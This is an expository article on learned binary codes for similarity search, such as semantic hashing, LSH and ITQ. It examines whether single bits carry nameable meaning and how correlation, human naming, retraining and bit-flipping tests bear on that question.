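# Do individual bits in learned binary codes carry human-readable meaning?

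## How binary codes for search are learned

A learned binary code is a fixed-length string of 0s and 1s that a trained function assigns to an item such as an image or a document. Similar items get similar strings, so a search system can find the items most like a query by comparing short strings instead of the items themselves. Each bit, or position in the string, splits the collection into two groups, the items with value 1 and the items with value 0. If every item in the first group had wings and no item in the second did, a person could read that bit as "has wings". Whether anyone can read the bits of trained codes this way depends a good deal on how engineers train them, and engineers have mostly trained them to save memory and time.

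### Memory and speed

A modern search system usually starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a neural network computes for an item so that similar items get similar lists. In an example from *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026), embeddings for one million text passages, with 1,024 numbers each and 32 bits per number, take up 4.10 gigabytes. Keeping only the sign (positive or negative) of the first 128 numbers in each list gives each passage a short binary code and reduces the total to 0.02 gigabytes. However, different items can then get the same code, as a query and the passage that answers it do in this example, and the system can't rank near neighbours that share a code against each other.

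In practice the loss is often small. Breuer (2026), in *SQLite is Enough. Lexical, Semantic, and Hybrid Search with scrydb*, kept one bit per embedding coordinate (1 if the number is above zero, 0 otherwise) and tested the codes on eight public document collections. Searching with the codes alone beat BM25, the standard keyword-matching score, on all eight. Breuer also used the codes to pick 1,000 candidates and re-ranked them with the full embeddings. The scores for the top ten results matched, to three decimals, those of a full-precision search through the entire collection.

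The comparison itself is simple. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions in which they differ. Take three 4-bit codes:

- A = 1011
- B = 1001
- C = 0110

A and B differ only in the third position, so their distance is 1. A and C differ in the first, second and fourth positions, so their distance is 3. B and C differ in all four, so their distance is 4. If A is the query, B ranks above C. A computer calculates the distance between two codes in two very fast steps. It applies XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, at each position (A and B give 0010), and then counts the 1s.

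### Compression through a narrow layer

The idea of learning such codes with a deep neural network goes back to *Semantic Hashing* (Salakhutdinov and Hinton, 2007), which used an autoencoder. *An analysis on the use of autoencoders for representation learning* (Charte, Charte and colleagues, 2020) describes an autoencoder as an encoder and a decoder joined by a coding layer. The encoder turns the input into a code, the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the input from that code, and training reduces the difference between the input and the approximation. A narrow coding layer forces the network to keep whatever helps most in rebuilding the input and drop the rest.

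Salakhutdinov and Hinton fed in documents as counts of the 2,000 most frequent words. Two layers of 500 units led to a coding layer of, in one version, 128 units. Left alone, those units would have taken values anywhere between 0 and 1, and a system that rounded them afterwards would have thrown away information the decoder relied on. The remedy was noise. During the final stage of training, the researchers added random disturbances to the input of every code unit. A unit whose input sits near the middle of its range gives an unreliable output under such noise, while a unit with a strongly positive or strongly negative input gives almost the same output every time. Training therefore pushed the inputs to the extremes and the outputs towards 0 and 1, after which a fixed threshold turned them into bits. (The threshold was 0.1 rather than 0.5, because many more values lay near 0 than near 1.)

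The researchers used topic labels only after training, to check whether retrieved documents were relevant. On a 3 GHz processor of the time, comparing a query with a million documents took 3.6 milliseconds with 128-bit codes, against 72 milliseconds with 128 real numbers from an older method, latent semantic analysis. The codes also retrieved better. When the researchers turned the older method's numbers into bits by cutting each at its midpoint, the results became much worse. *Spruce* (2026), a system for private document search, reports a similar result for current embeddings. Taking the signs of the raw coordinates retrieves less well than a code trained for Hamming distance. Raw signs can be good enough, as Breuer's tests show, but training the bits is worthwhile when their number is limited.

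With very short codes, the system can search without comparing codes at all. Salakhutdinov and Hinton gave 402,207 news stories 20-bit codes and treated each code as an address in the computer's memory. There are about a million addresses, so each holds 0.4 stories on average. To answer a query, the system computes the query's address and retrieves everything stored at any address that differs from it in at most 4 bits. This covers 6,196 addresses and about 2,500 stories, and takes roughly half a millisecond. Near the end of the paper, they describe the same procedure in terms of sets. Each bit stands for a set containing about half the collection, and looking up an address means intersecting those sets. They don't say what the members of a set have in common.

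### Codes from planes

Some methods don't need a deep network. An embedding with *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and a plane through the origin divides that space in two. The side an item falls on can serve as a bit.

Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, showed that the planes can be entirely random. For each bit, draw a random direction **r** and give an item **u** the value 1 if the product **r**·**u** is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. A random plane separates two items only if it happens to pass through the angle between their arrows, so for two items at an angle θ

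P(same bit) = 1 − θ/π.

Two items 30 degrees apart disagree on a given bit with probability one sixth, so their 60-bit codes will differ in about 10 positions. Someone who sees only the two codes can estimate the angle from the fraction of bits that differ. The method belongs to a family known as locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), in which similar items are more likely to get the same value. Its weakness is that the number of differing bits varies by chance, typically by about 3 in this example, and only longer codes reduce the relative error.

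Learned planes do better at short lengths. *Iterative Quantization*, by Gong, Lazebnik and colleagues, proposed a method called ITQ that became a standard point of comparison. It starts with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. For a code of *c* bits, ITQ keeps the top *c* directions. Taking the sign along each direction at this point would cause two problems. The first few directions usually carry far more of the variation than the last few, yet each would get exactly one bit. A cut along a principal direction can also run through a dense cluster, so that close neighbours get different codes.

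ITQ deals with both troubles by rotating the data before taking signs. The possible codes, written with −1 in place of 0, are the corners of a cube in *c* dimensions, and taking signs moves every point to its nearest corner. If **V** holds the reduced data, **R** is the rotation and **B** holds the codes, the method looks for the **R** and **B** that make

‖**B** − **VR**‖²

as small as possible, where the double bars stand for the sum of squared differences over all points and all positions. It goes back and forth between two steps. With the rotation fixed, the best codes are the signs of the rotated data. With the codes fixed, finding the best rotation is an old problem in matrix algebra with an exact solution. Neither step can increase the error, and Gong and colleagues stopped after 50 rounds. In their two-dimensional illustration the average error was 1.00 without rotation, 0.93 with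 a random one and 0.88 with the rotation ITQ found, and only the last kept the clusters whole.

Gong and colleagues show that if one set of directions is the best solution to the simplified problem that principal component analysis solves, every rotation of that set is equally good. The method can therefore choose a rotation solely to minimize rounding error. Each final bit then depends on a blend of the principal directions, which is relevant to whether bits can have separate meanings.

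### Where the similarity comes from

A method that pulls similar items together needs information about which items are similar. Li, Wang and Kang (2015), in *Feature Learning based Deep Supervised Hashing with Pairwise Labels*, make the usual distinction between unsupervised and supervised hashing. Unsupervised methods, such as semantic hashing and the basic form of ITQ, use only the items themselves. Supervised methods also use labels that people have provided, which often mark pairs of items as similar or dissimilar. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they counted two images as similar if both belonged to the same class.

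A code trained with class labels need not have learned anything about the classes bit by bit, as the formula Li and colleagues start from shows. They write codes in −1s and 1s and set the probability that a pair is similar to σ(½ **b**ᵢ·**b**ⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The product **b**ᵢ·**b**ⱼ adds 1 for every position where the codes agree and subtracts 1 for every position where they differ, so it equals *c* − 2*d* for codes of length *c* at Hamming distance *d*. The probability is therefore σ(*c*/2 − *d*). For a 12-bit code it is about 0.98 at distance 2, exactly 0.5 at distance 6 and about 0.02 at distance 10. Training adjusts the codes until these probabilities fit the labels. The calculation uses only whether two images belong together, not the names of their classes, so training influences only the total number of positions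 where their codes differ.

More recent systems keep this logic but change how they form the pairs. Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2025), in *Image Hashing via Cross-View Code Alignment in the Age of Foundation Models*, train codes of 16, 32 and 64 bits on top of large pretrained image networks. In the unsupervised version, a pair consists of two altered copies of one image, such as two different crops. In the supervised version, it consists of an image and a representative of its class, such as the class average. Both versions train the two codes to agree. Giving every image the same code would satisfy that goal, so the method adds a second term that rewards variety among the codes, which collapsed when the term was left out.

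Both kinds are similarity-trained codes, meaning that the model is trained only to give similar items nearby codes, without attribute labels. Attributes are properties, such as "striped", that people can name and judge present or absent.

### Training through a hard threshold

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's internal numbers would change the error, then adjusts the numbers to reduce it. Every neural method has to get around the problem that this doesn't work through a hard threshold. If a bit switches at zero, moving a unit's input from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the bit, so the calculated effect is zero and gives no indication of which way to adjust the numbers.

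One solution is to train with a smooth substitute for the sign function. *DSCH-Loss* (2026) describes networks that output "almost-binary" codes, whose entries are still real numbers, and take the signs only after training. The distances used in training therefore differ somewhat from those used in search.

The other common solution keeps the threshold but replaces its gradient. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, call it the straight-through estimator and credit it to a 2012 lecture by Hinton. When the network computes its output, the threshold produces a true 0 or 1. When the error signal travels back, it passes through unchanged, as if the threshold were not there. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the wrong gradient. Its direction is still right with a single layer of such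 units, but that is not guaranteed with several layers. The method still trained well in their experiments.

Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, use the trick for text codes in a form that fits on one line:

Z = B + p − stopgrad(p).

Here p is the probability that a bit is 1, B is the bit's value (0 or 1), and stopgrad marks a quantity that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. If p is 0.7 and B is 1, the decoder receives 1 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 1. In the backward pass, B and the last term count as constants, so the gradient reaches p as if the decoder had used p itself. *Matryoshka Hash Representations for Model-Aware Compact Semantic Retrieval* (2026) applies the same estimator to 256-bit document codes and keeps the query in real numbers.

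### What search needs from a single bit

After training, search uses little besides the codes. The image system in *Beyond Post-Quantization* (2026) discards the rest of the network's output and ranks database images by the Hamming distance between their codes and the query's. *Spectral Hashing*, by Weiss, Torralba and Fergus, lists three requirements for a good code: it should be easy to compute for a new item, short, and similar for similar items. It does not require individual bits to be readable. Codes made from random planes meet the similarity requirement if they have enough bits, even though nobody chose any of the planes for what lies on either side.

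A made-up example shows how much freedom the distances leave. Here are two 4-bit codes for the same four animals:

| Animal | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0000 | 1000 |
| Zebra | 0011 | 0100 |
| Cat | 0101 | 0010 |
| Tiger | 0110 | 0001 |

In both codes every animal is at distance 2 from every other, so any search among the four gives the same result with either. In the first code, the first bit is 0 for all four animals, the second picks out the cat and the tiger, the third picks out the two striped animals, and the fourth picks out the zebra and the cat, a pair with no ordinary name. In the second code, each bit picks out one animal. A training goal that depends only on the distances between whole codes rates the two equally, so it does not favor a bit for "striped" over a bit for zebras and cats.

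## What counts as a bit having a meaning

Suppose someone sorts animal photographs into two piles by one bit of their codes and concludes from the piles that the bit means "striped". This could be a claim about a correlation, what people see, photographs nobody has looked at yet, the training method, or how the search system uses the bit. A bit can pass the test for one of these claims and fail the others.

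| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The bit correlates with "striped" | Compare the bit with labels on many items, and with the best match that chance would produce |
| People can name the bit's split | Show people items from both sides without suggesting a word, and mix in meaningless splits |
| The name works on new items | Have people who know only the name predict the bit for items that played no part in choosing it |
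| The bit comes back | Retrain from a different random start and look for a bit with nearly the same split |
| Changing the bit has the effect its name implies | Flip the bit, leave the others alone and check the results |

A bit is nameable if people can describe it in a way that still holds for new items. Its correlation with an existing list of attributes is easier to measure, but the results can be misleading in several ways.

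### Correlation with an attribute

The simplest score is the share of items on which the bit and the attribute agree. It is misleading when the attribute is rare. If 50 of 1,000 photographs show striped animals, a bit that is always 0 agrees with the labels 95% of the time, although it carries no information.

Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging two shares: the striped photographs with bit 1, and the unstriped photographs with bit 0. The constant bit gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, no better than a coin. The phi correlation, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes/no variables, uses all four counts. Write n₁₁ for the number of photographs with bit 1 and stripes, n₁₀ for bit 1 without stripes, n₀₁ for bit 0 with stripes and n₀₀ for neither. Then

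φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)].

It is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for a perfect match with 0 and 1 swapped, and 0 for no relation. (For a constant bit the formula gives 0/0, which it is sensible to count as 0.)

| Bit | Agreement | Balanced accuracy | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 95% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 for all 50 striped photographs and 50 others | 95% | 0.97 | 0.69 |
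| 1 for 40 striped photographs and 10 others | 98% | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Balanced accuracy gives its highest score to a bit for which only half the items on the 1 side are striped. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found this kind of bias when they tested 18 scores by corrupting correct labels. They either removed half of the positive labels at random, making the description too narrow, or doubled their number, making it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. For units in real networks, plain accuracy fell in only 24% of the too-narrow cases and 70% of the too-broad ones. Balanced accuracy as calculated here fell in 64% of the too-narrow cases. A version that averages over the two sides of the unit instead of the attribute fell in 54% of the too-broad cases. Correlation fell in over 99% of cases in both tests, so phi is the better default.

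Even phi needs a baseline, because a search over many pairs will find some correlations by chance. With 64 bits and 85 attributes, there are 5,440 pairs. If the codes were unrelated to the attributes, correlations measured on 1,000 items would still scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√1000 = 0.032. The largest of the 5,440, ignoring sign, would typically be about 0.12, nearly four standard deviations from zero. A table listing the best attribute for each bit would show many correlations around 0.08 or 0.09. One remedy is to shuffle the attribute labels among the items, search for the best pair again, repeat this a few hundred times, and trust only correlations that exceed those that shuffling produces.

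The right way to shuffle the labels depends on how people assigned them. Often they label whole classes, so every zebra counts as striped. If photographs of one class also get similar codes, 1,000 photographs from 50 classes behave more like 50 observations, and the best match expected by chance rises to around 0.5. In that case the labels have to be shuffled between whole classes.

Another mistake is to conclude that individual bits represent an attribute because the whole code predicts it. If a horse has the code 00, a zebra 01, a tiger 10 and a cat 11, the striped animals are exactly those whose two bits differ, so the XOR of the bits predicts "striped" perfectly. But each value of each bit is shared by one striped and one unstriped animal, so each bit's phi correlation with "striped" is zero.

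Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found a similar result in the language model GPT-2 XL. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect a concept from the activity of a few neurons, and scored it with F1, which combines two error rates and has a maximum of 1. The probe scored 0.29 with one random neuron and 0.69 with 16 random neurons, close to the 0.73 it scored with 16 neurons whose descriptions resembled the concept. When a probe can combine enough units, its success is weak evidence about any one of them.

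### Whether people can name the split

A list of attributes only helps if it includes the right one. The alternative is to show people the split and ask what they see. Parikh and Grauman (2011) did this in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, using flat cuts through a space of image features, the same sort of cut that produces a bit in ITQ. They wanted attributes that people could name and that also helped a computer distinguish eight kinds of outdoor scene in one image collection, or eight kinds of animal in another. The features described either an image's colors or its overall layout, and each combination of image collection and feature type had 247 candidate cuts.

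For each candidate, the researchers built a collage of 45 images in 15 columns, running from far on one side of the cut to far on the other. They picked images that were typical in all other respects, so that ideally only one property changed across the collage. Twenty online workers named the property, said whether it increased or decreased from left to right, and rated it from 1 ("very subtle") to 4 ("obvious"). The researchers told them not to use the names of objects, scenes or animals. A split counted as nameable if its average rating was above 3.

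The names people gave included "spotted", "green" and "congested". For the 50 most obvious splits, about 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word, compared with about 6 for the 50 subtlest. One split that people could not name put elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side, and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other. The procedure had proposed it because it was useful for telling the animals apart. Parikh and Grauman write that being nameable and useful for such distinctions appear to be at odds.

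They also found that nameable cuts are mathematically similar. A model fitted to cuts that people had named could predict, better than chance, which other cuts were nameable. However, Maji points out in *A Taxonomy of Part and Attribute Discovery Techniques* that the method needs a feature space whose directions are likely to correspond to something meaningful.

I would not take the obviousness ratings at face value.

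The lowest available answer was "very subtle", because the researchers wanted people to keep looking for a pattern, and people who look for patterns tend to find them. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) measured this tendency in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using the language model BERT. They showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern about as often in the ten sentences with the highest values on one neuron (80% of sets) as in the ten most extreme sentences along a random direction (82%). The neurons look meaningful only when compared with sentences drawn at random, for which the figure was 14%.

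This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the extreme of any direction tend to resemble each other. Similarity-trained codes also place similar items close together, by design. Items far from a cut can therefore look alike even if the cut is random. A fair test has to sample from the whole of each side, including items near the cut, and compare the answers with those for random cuts.

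A quick inspection can also miss a bit's meaning. *LLC* (2021), which presents a method for learning accurate short codes, found no interpretation for the splits it inspected, but allowed that deeper analysis might reveal what the bits had learned. Careful human testing takes a lot of effort, and *Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods* (2016) replaces it with a numerical distance from a set of meaningful attributes.

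### Whether the name works on new items

Parikh and Grauman's eight animals included a giraffe, and "long-neck" was among the names people gave. A short follow-up, *Interactive Discovery of Task-Specific Nameable Attributes*, reports that the system described a zebra, which was not in its training images, as "black", "white" and "long-neck". The color names fit the zebra better than "long-neck" did.

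A bit's name may fit new items from the same source but fail on items from another. When Bolukbasi and colleagues examined one neuron on questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates, and on novels they fitted neither description. Across four text collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. A name should therefore also be tested on items from a different collection.

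A description of a bit can be wrong by covering items where the bit is 0 or by leaving out items where it is 1. Huang and colleagues tested for both errors in GPT-4's descriptions of 300 neurons, using only descriptions that had done well on an automated score. The neurons were active on only 64% of the test inputs that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the inputs that activated the neurons. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

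Claims about what a bit means sometimes rest on only a few examples. *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication* (2026) shows images from two classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, sorted by the first bit of a learned code. The images with value 0 contain people and those with value 1 don't. From this, the paper suggests that individual bits can represent cues shared across classes. That may be right, but two classes are weak evidence, and a better test would be to predict the bit for photographs from many other classes.

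### What a 0 means

In that example, 0 goes with the presence of people and 1 with their absence. Swapping 0 and 1 at the same position in every code leaves all the Hamming distances unchanged, so training by similarity doesn't favor either arrangement. Many learning algorithms are also unaffected by such a swap. Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, note that a standard method for learning decision trees builds the same tree if the two values are swapped.

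To people, the two values of a bit are not always equally meaningful. If 1 means "striped", then 0 covers horses, frogs and ships, which have little in common except a lack of stripes. Search still counts a shared 0 as just as much evidence of similarity as a shared 1. If 1 means "outdoors", both values may have a name, since most other photographs are taken indoors. If 1 means "smiling", 0 can include both faces that aren't smiling and things like buildings, to which the property doesn't apply.

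Some properties also vary by degree. In *Relative Attributes* (2011), Parikh and Grauman argue that labels such as "smiling" or "not smiling" don't capture that one person can smile more than another. A bit must code a half-smile as either 0 or 1. In a good naming test, people describe the items coded 0 and the items coded 1 separately, and the items include borderline cases like this one.

### Whether the bit comes back

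Training usually starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same data can produce different bits. To check, a researcher can encode the same items with both codes and calculate phi between each bit from one run and every bit from the other, since the order of the bits doesn't matter. A phi near −1 also counts as a match, because swapping 0 with 1 doesn't matter either. Codes made from fresh random planes would generally fail this test, however well they preserve similarity.

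The most detailed evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in one large autoencoder were shared across runs with different random starts. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and counted how often each feature of one run had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many had a match in almost every run, and a smaller group had one in almost none.

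As a group, the features that differed between runs covered much the same part of the space each time, so the autoencoders had found similar information and divided it up differently. People or language models can often describe such a feature, for instance as responding to a certain fragment of a word. But a feature can be described well and still not appear in the next training run, so anyone who relies on its name has to check it again after retraining.

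### Whether changing the bit does what the name says

A system can encode a property without using it, so Huang and colleagues added a test in which they changed neurons' values. Given the text "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value with the one it has for a different year should change the answer accordingly. In experiments with GPT-2 XL, they found no evidence that the neurons played the role their descriptions implied.

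For a search code, the equivalent is to flip one bit of the query and search again. This brings every item with the new value closer by exactly 1 and moves every other item away by 1, so the results shift towards the other side of the split whatever the bit means. If the bit means "striped", flipping it in the code of a horse photograph should bring up more striped animals, and more of them than flipping any other bit does. A bit can fail this test even if it correlates well with stripes across the whole collection, because the photographs nearest to the horse that have a 1 might have it for another reason, such as a fence in the background.

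### Why good search results are no evidence

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2016) showed in *How should we evaluate supervised hashing?* that retrieving the right images is weak evidence that a code captures meaningful properties. The usual test of supervised codes counts a retrieved image as correct if it belongs to the same class as the query. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier and stored each database image's class number in binary. For a query, the system predicts the class and returns the images with that number first.

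The standard measure, mean average precision, gives a query the full score if all correct images come before any incorrect ones. This happens whenever the classifier gets the query's class right, so the overall score is at least as high as the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 4 bits per image scored 87.0%, while a 48-bit code from a deep hashing method scored 62.1%. With older, hand-designed image features, 4 bits scored 73.0% and a 128-bit code scored 71.2%. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 10 bits scored 66.4% and a competing method's 128-bit code scored 62.0%. When most of the database had no labels, the short codes no longer beat the competing methods, but longer codes made from the classifier's probabilities with untrained cuts still did.

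The bits of such a class number mean very little. Number the ten CIFAR-10 classes alphabetically from 0:

| Class | Code | Class | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0000 | Dog | 0101 |
| Automobile | 0001 | Frog | 0110 |
| Bird | 0010 | Horse | 0111 |
| Cat | 0011 | Ship | 1000 |
| Deer | 0100 | Truck | 1001 |

The last bit of the binary class number is 1 for automobiles, cats, dogs, horses and trucks. It means only that the class number is odd. Still, someone who saw only the images might call it "things a family could own", which would work fairly well on new photographs of the same ten classes. The bit's phi correlation with "domestic animal" (cat, dog and horse) is 0.65 if the classes are equally common, and more photographs would not reduce it, since there would still be only ten classes. The "family could own" name can fail on a new class. If tractors become number 10, their code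 is 1010 and the last bit is 0, even though a family could own a tractor.

There are about 29 billion ways to give ten classes different 4-bit codes. They all give the same search results, because the system only checks which class a code stands for, but the last bit can split the classes in almost any way. Sablayrolles and colleagues proposed testing codes on classes left out of training. This removes the advantage of memorized class numbers, but the test still scores the whole code and not each bit.

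Experiments on image networks show more directly that a network can perform almost as well when fewer of its single units have a recognizable meaning. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many different labeled concepts had a matching unit in one layer of a network. They then rotated the layer's representation at random, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The rotation loses no information and later layers can undo it exactly, but the number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. In a longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), later layers retrained on the rotated units reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without rotation.

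The drop doesn't occur everywhere. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that in some layers of newer networks, at points with no activation function (the step applied to each unit separately), rotation left the number of interpretable units unchanged or raised it, so the original units at those points were no easier to interpret than random blends of them.

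Giving up readable bits sometimes improves performance. Dietterich and Bakiri describe a code for handwritten digits with six meaningful bits, such as "contains a vertical line" and "contains a closed curve". The codes for 4 and 5 differ in only one position, so one wrong bit can turn one digit into the other. Their alternative code has 15 bits, and each bit splits the digits into two groups chosen without regard to meaning. The codes for any two digits differ in at least seven positions, so the system can recover from three wrong bits. Across a range of tasks, predictions were more accurate with codes of this kind than with the older approaches.

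## What inspection of ordinary search codes found

The most direct evidence comes from *Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods* (Liu, Wiliem, Chen and Lovell, 2016), which compared bits from five methods using human judgments and a numerical score. Three come from search and use no labels: locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), which uses random planes; spectral hashing, which is designed to keep near neighbours together; and ITQ. The other two, DBC and PiCoDes, learn from the class labels of the training images. Later work on codes from deep networks is less systematic and relies on a handful of bits.

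### Two methods that learn from classes

*Attribute discovery via predictable discriminative binary codes* (Rastegari, Farhadi and Forsyth, 2012) describes discriminative binary codes (DBC), which are meant to differ clearly between classes while letting a simple classifier predict every bit from the image. These aims can conflict. For example, if a photograph of a poodle looks more like a sheep than like other dogs, giving it the dogs' code produces bits that are hard to predict. DBC therefore separates the classes unless there is strong visual evidence against it. Each bit comes from a cut through the image features with as wide a margin as possible, so that similar images rarely end up on opposite sides. Rastegari and colleagues report that the codes can discover attributes that help to tell classes apart.

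*PICODES*, by Bergamo, Torresani and Fitzgibbon, addresses a different use, in which someone supplies pictures of a category that nobody had planned for and the system has to find more in a large image collection. The images are stored as short codes, some as small as 16 bytes (128 bits). Each bit is again a cut through the image features. For every training category, a simple classifier adds up weights attached to the bits and accepts an image if the total is high enough. Training adjusts the cuts and the weights together to reduce the classifiers' mistakes. Neither method uses attribute labels.

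The 2016 comparison used three collections of photographs for which people had labeled attributes:

| Collection | Images | Classes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a-Pascal a-Yahoo (objects) | 15,339 | 32 | 64 |
| Animals with Attributes | 35,474 | 50 | 85 |
| SUN Attribute (scenes) | 14,340 | 717 | 102 |

The methods learned from 20 of the object classes, 40 of the animal classes and 144 of the scene classes. The researchers then examined the bits on test images. The animal test images came from the ten remaining animal classes.

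### What people saw

For the user study, each method produced 32 bits. The researchers used only the objects and the scenes, because they thought judging the animals would take knowledge of zoology. University staff and students from fields such as engineering, history and philosophy gave over 100 responses, each covering eight randomly chosen bits. For each bit, they looked at images with one value and images with the other, and said whether the two sets showed a consistent visual concept. The figures are the percentages of yes answers.

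| Method | Uses class labels | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSH | No | 0 | 0 |
| ITQ | No | 20 | 22 |
| Spectral hashing | No | 34 | 25 |
| DBC | Yes | 32 | 30 |
| PiCoDes | Yes | 71 | 43 |

Most bits in the codes made for search did not look meaningful to people, but a good number did. LSH, which sorts photographs by random planes, serves as a control. People found none of its bits meaningful, which makes the yes answers for the other methods more credible. Bolukbasi and colleagues, however, did find apparent patterns along random directions in BERT. The difference may come from the image features, which describe texture, edges and color with hand-designed formulas and probably group similar photographs less tightly than BERT groups similar sentences.

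Small differences in the table mean little. The 100 responses covered eight bits each, which makes 800 judgments, or about 80 for each of the ten figures if the researchers spread them evenly. A figure near 30 would then have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The real error is larger, because the judgments cover only 32 bits and several people judged the same ones. The gap between PiCoDes and the other methods on the objects is far too large to be chance, but the order of ITQ, spectral hashing and DBC on the scenes could easily change in another study.

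The percentages also combine how many bits people recognized with how many people recognized each bit. The 43 percent for PiCoDes on the scenes could mean that everyone recognized a concept in 14 of the 32 bits, or that a little under half of the people who saw each bit recognized a concept in it. In the second case, there might be no bit on which people agree. The question also didn't ask people to name the concept, so two people could both answer yes while thinking of different concepts, and nobody used a name to predict the bit for new photographs. A yes is therefore weaker evidence than the standard for a nameable bit requires.

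### Measuring the distance from human attributes

The researchers estimated that one person would need 320 minutes to check 32 bits from each of five methods, whereas computing their score took 105 seconds for all the collections. The score builds on Parikh and Grauman's finding that nameable cuts resemble one another mathematically. If that is right, a meaningful bit should lie close to attributes that people have already labeled.

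To calculate the score, write a bit as a column **z** with one entry per test image, +1 or −1. Write each human-labeled attribute the same way, and put these columns side by side in a table **A**. The distance of the bit from the attributes is the smallest possible value of

‖**Ar** − **z**‖²,

where **r** is a list of weights, one per attribute. The distance for a whole code is the average over its bits. With no restriction on the weights, a bit could come out close by combining dozens of attributes in ways no person would recognize, so the researchers used two restricted versions. In one, the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the bit has to resemble a weighted average of human attributes. In the other, each bit gets a single attribute as its partner, and no attribute can serve two bits. The distance then depends only on how many images the bit and its partner disagree about.

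A raw distance of, say, 50 is hard to interpret, so the researchers calibrated it with random bits. They divided the human attributes into two groups and measured how far the second group was from the first. Then they added random bits to the second group, which increased its average distance, until it was as far away as the code they wanted to score. If the second group has *m* human attributes and it takes *g* random bits to reach that point, the score is

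100 × *m* / (*m* + *g*).

With 32 human attributes in the group, a score of 80 means 8 random bits were enough, while a score of 4 means it took 768 random bits. The final score averages the results for the two versions of the distance.

For the objects and the scenes, these scores ranked the five methods in the same order as people did. For the animals, spectral hashing came first with 86.9, ahead of PiCoDes with 75.7, but people did not check that result. Strong chance matches are also likely for the animals, because their labels apply to whole classes and the test images covered only ten classes.

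### Why rare bits score well

The good match with people's answers hides the score's failure to correct for prevalence, the share of images in which an attribute is present. Simple agreement has the same weakness. When most attributes are rare, a bit can score well just by being 0 for most images. This doesn't help a bit that is 1 for half of the photographs. If an attribute is present in 5% of the photographs, such a bit disagrees with it on at least 45% of them, even if the bit is 1 for every photograph that has the attribute.

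The distances published for 16-bit codes on the object photographs suggest that this happened. With one partner per bit, the average distance was 4,412 for random bits, 3,769 for ITQ, 3,500 for DBC, 359 for PiCoDes and 322 for the human attributes in the second group. An evenly split random bit disagrees with any attribute on about half the images, so if 4,412 corresponds to 50% disagreement, the distances for PiCoDes and the human attributes each correspond to about 4%. Each human attribute was paired with a different attribute, so their 96% agreement probably reflects pairs like "propeller" and "beak", which are both absent from nearly every photograph, rather than shared meaning. The PiCoDes bits agreed with their partners about as often, so they were probably 0 for most photographs too.

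The direction of a bit also affects the score. A bit that is 0 for every striped animal and 1 for every other animal splits the photographs exactly as "striped" does but disagrees with the attribute on every image. The first version of the distance has the same problem because it doesn't allow negative weights. Codes made for search are especially likely to lose points this way, since their training doesn't favor either direction.

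The participants never saw the scores, so none of this affected their answers directly, but rarity may have made their task easier too. Twenty photographs of airplanes stand out from the rest of the collection, while a bit that splits the collection in half leaves many kinds of image on each side. A bit that is 1 only for airplanes would count as a consistent visual concept in the user study, even though it only detects a class supplied in training.

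### The follow-up

In a later and longer paper, Liu, Wiliem and colleagues (2016), in *What is the Best Way for Extracting Meaningful Attributes from Pictures?*, added a collection of videos and a sixth method, kernel-based supervised hashing (KSH), which learns from pairs of images marked as similar or dissimilar. They had also noticed that the calibration depended heavily on which human attributes went into the first group. In the new version, 22 of the 64 object attributes always went there, because the other attributes could not reproduce them well. On the objects, the results changed as follows:

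| Method | Original score | Revised score | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSH | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| ITQ | 8.8 | 4.5 | 20 |
| DBC | 19.8 | 8.4 | 32 |
| Spectral hashing | 23.7 | 11.7 | 34 |
| KSH | – | 38.9 | 60 |
| PiCoDes | 81.2 | 63.3 | 71 |

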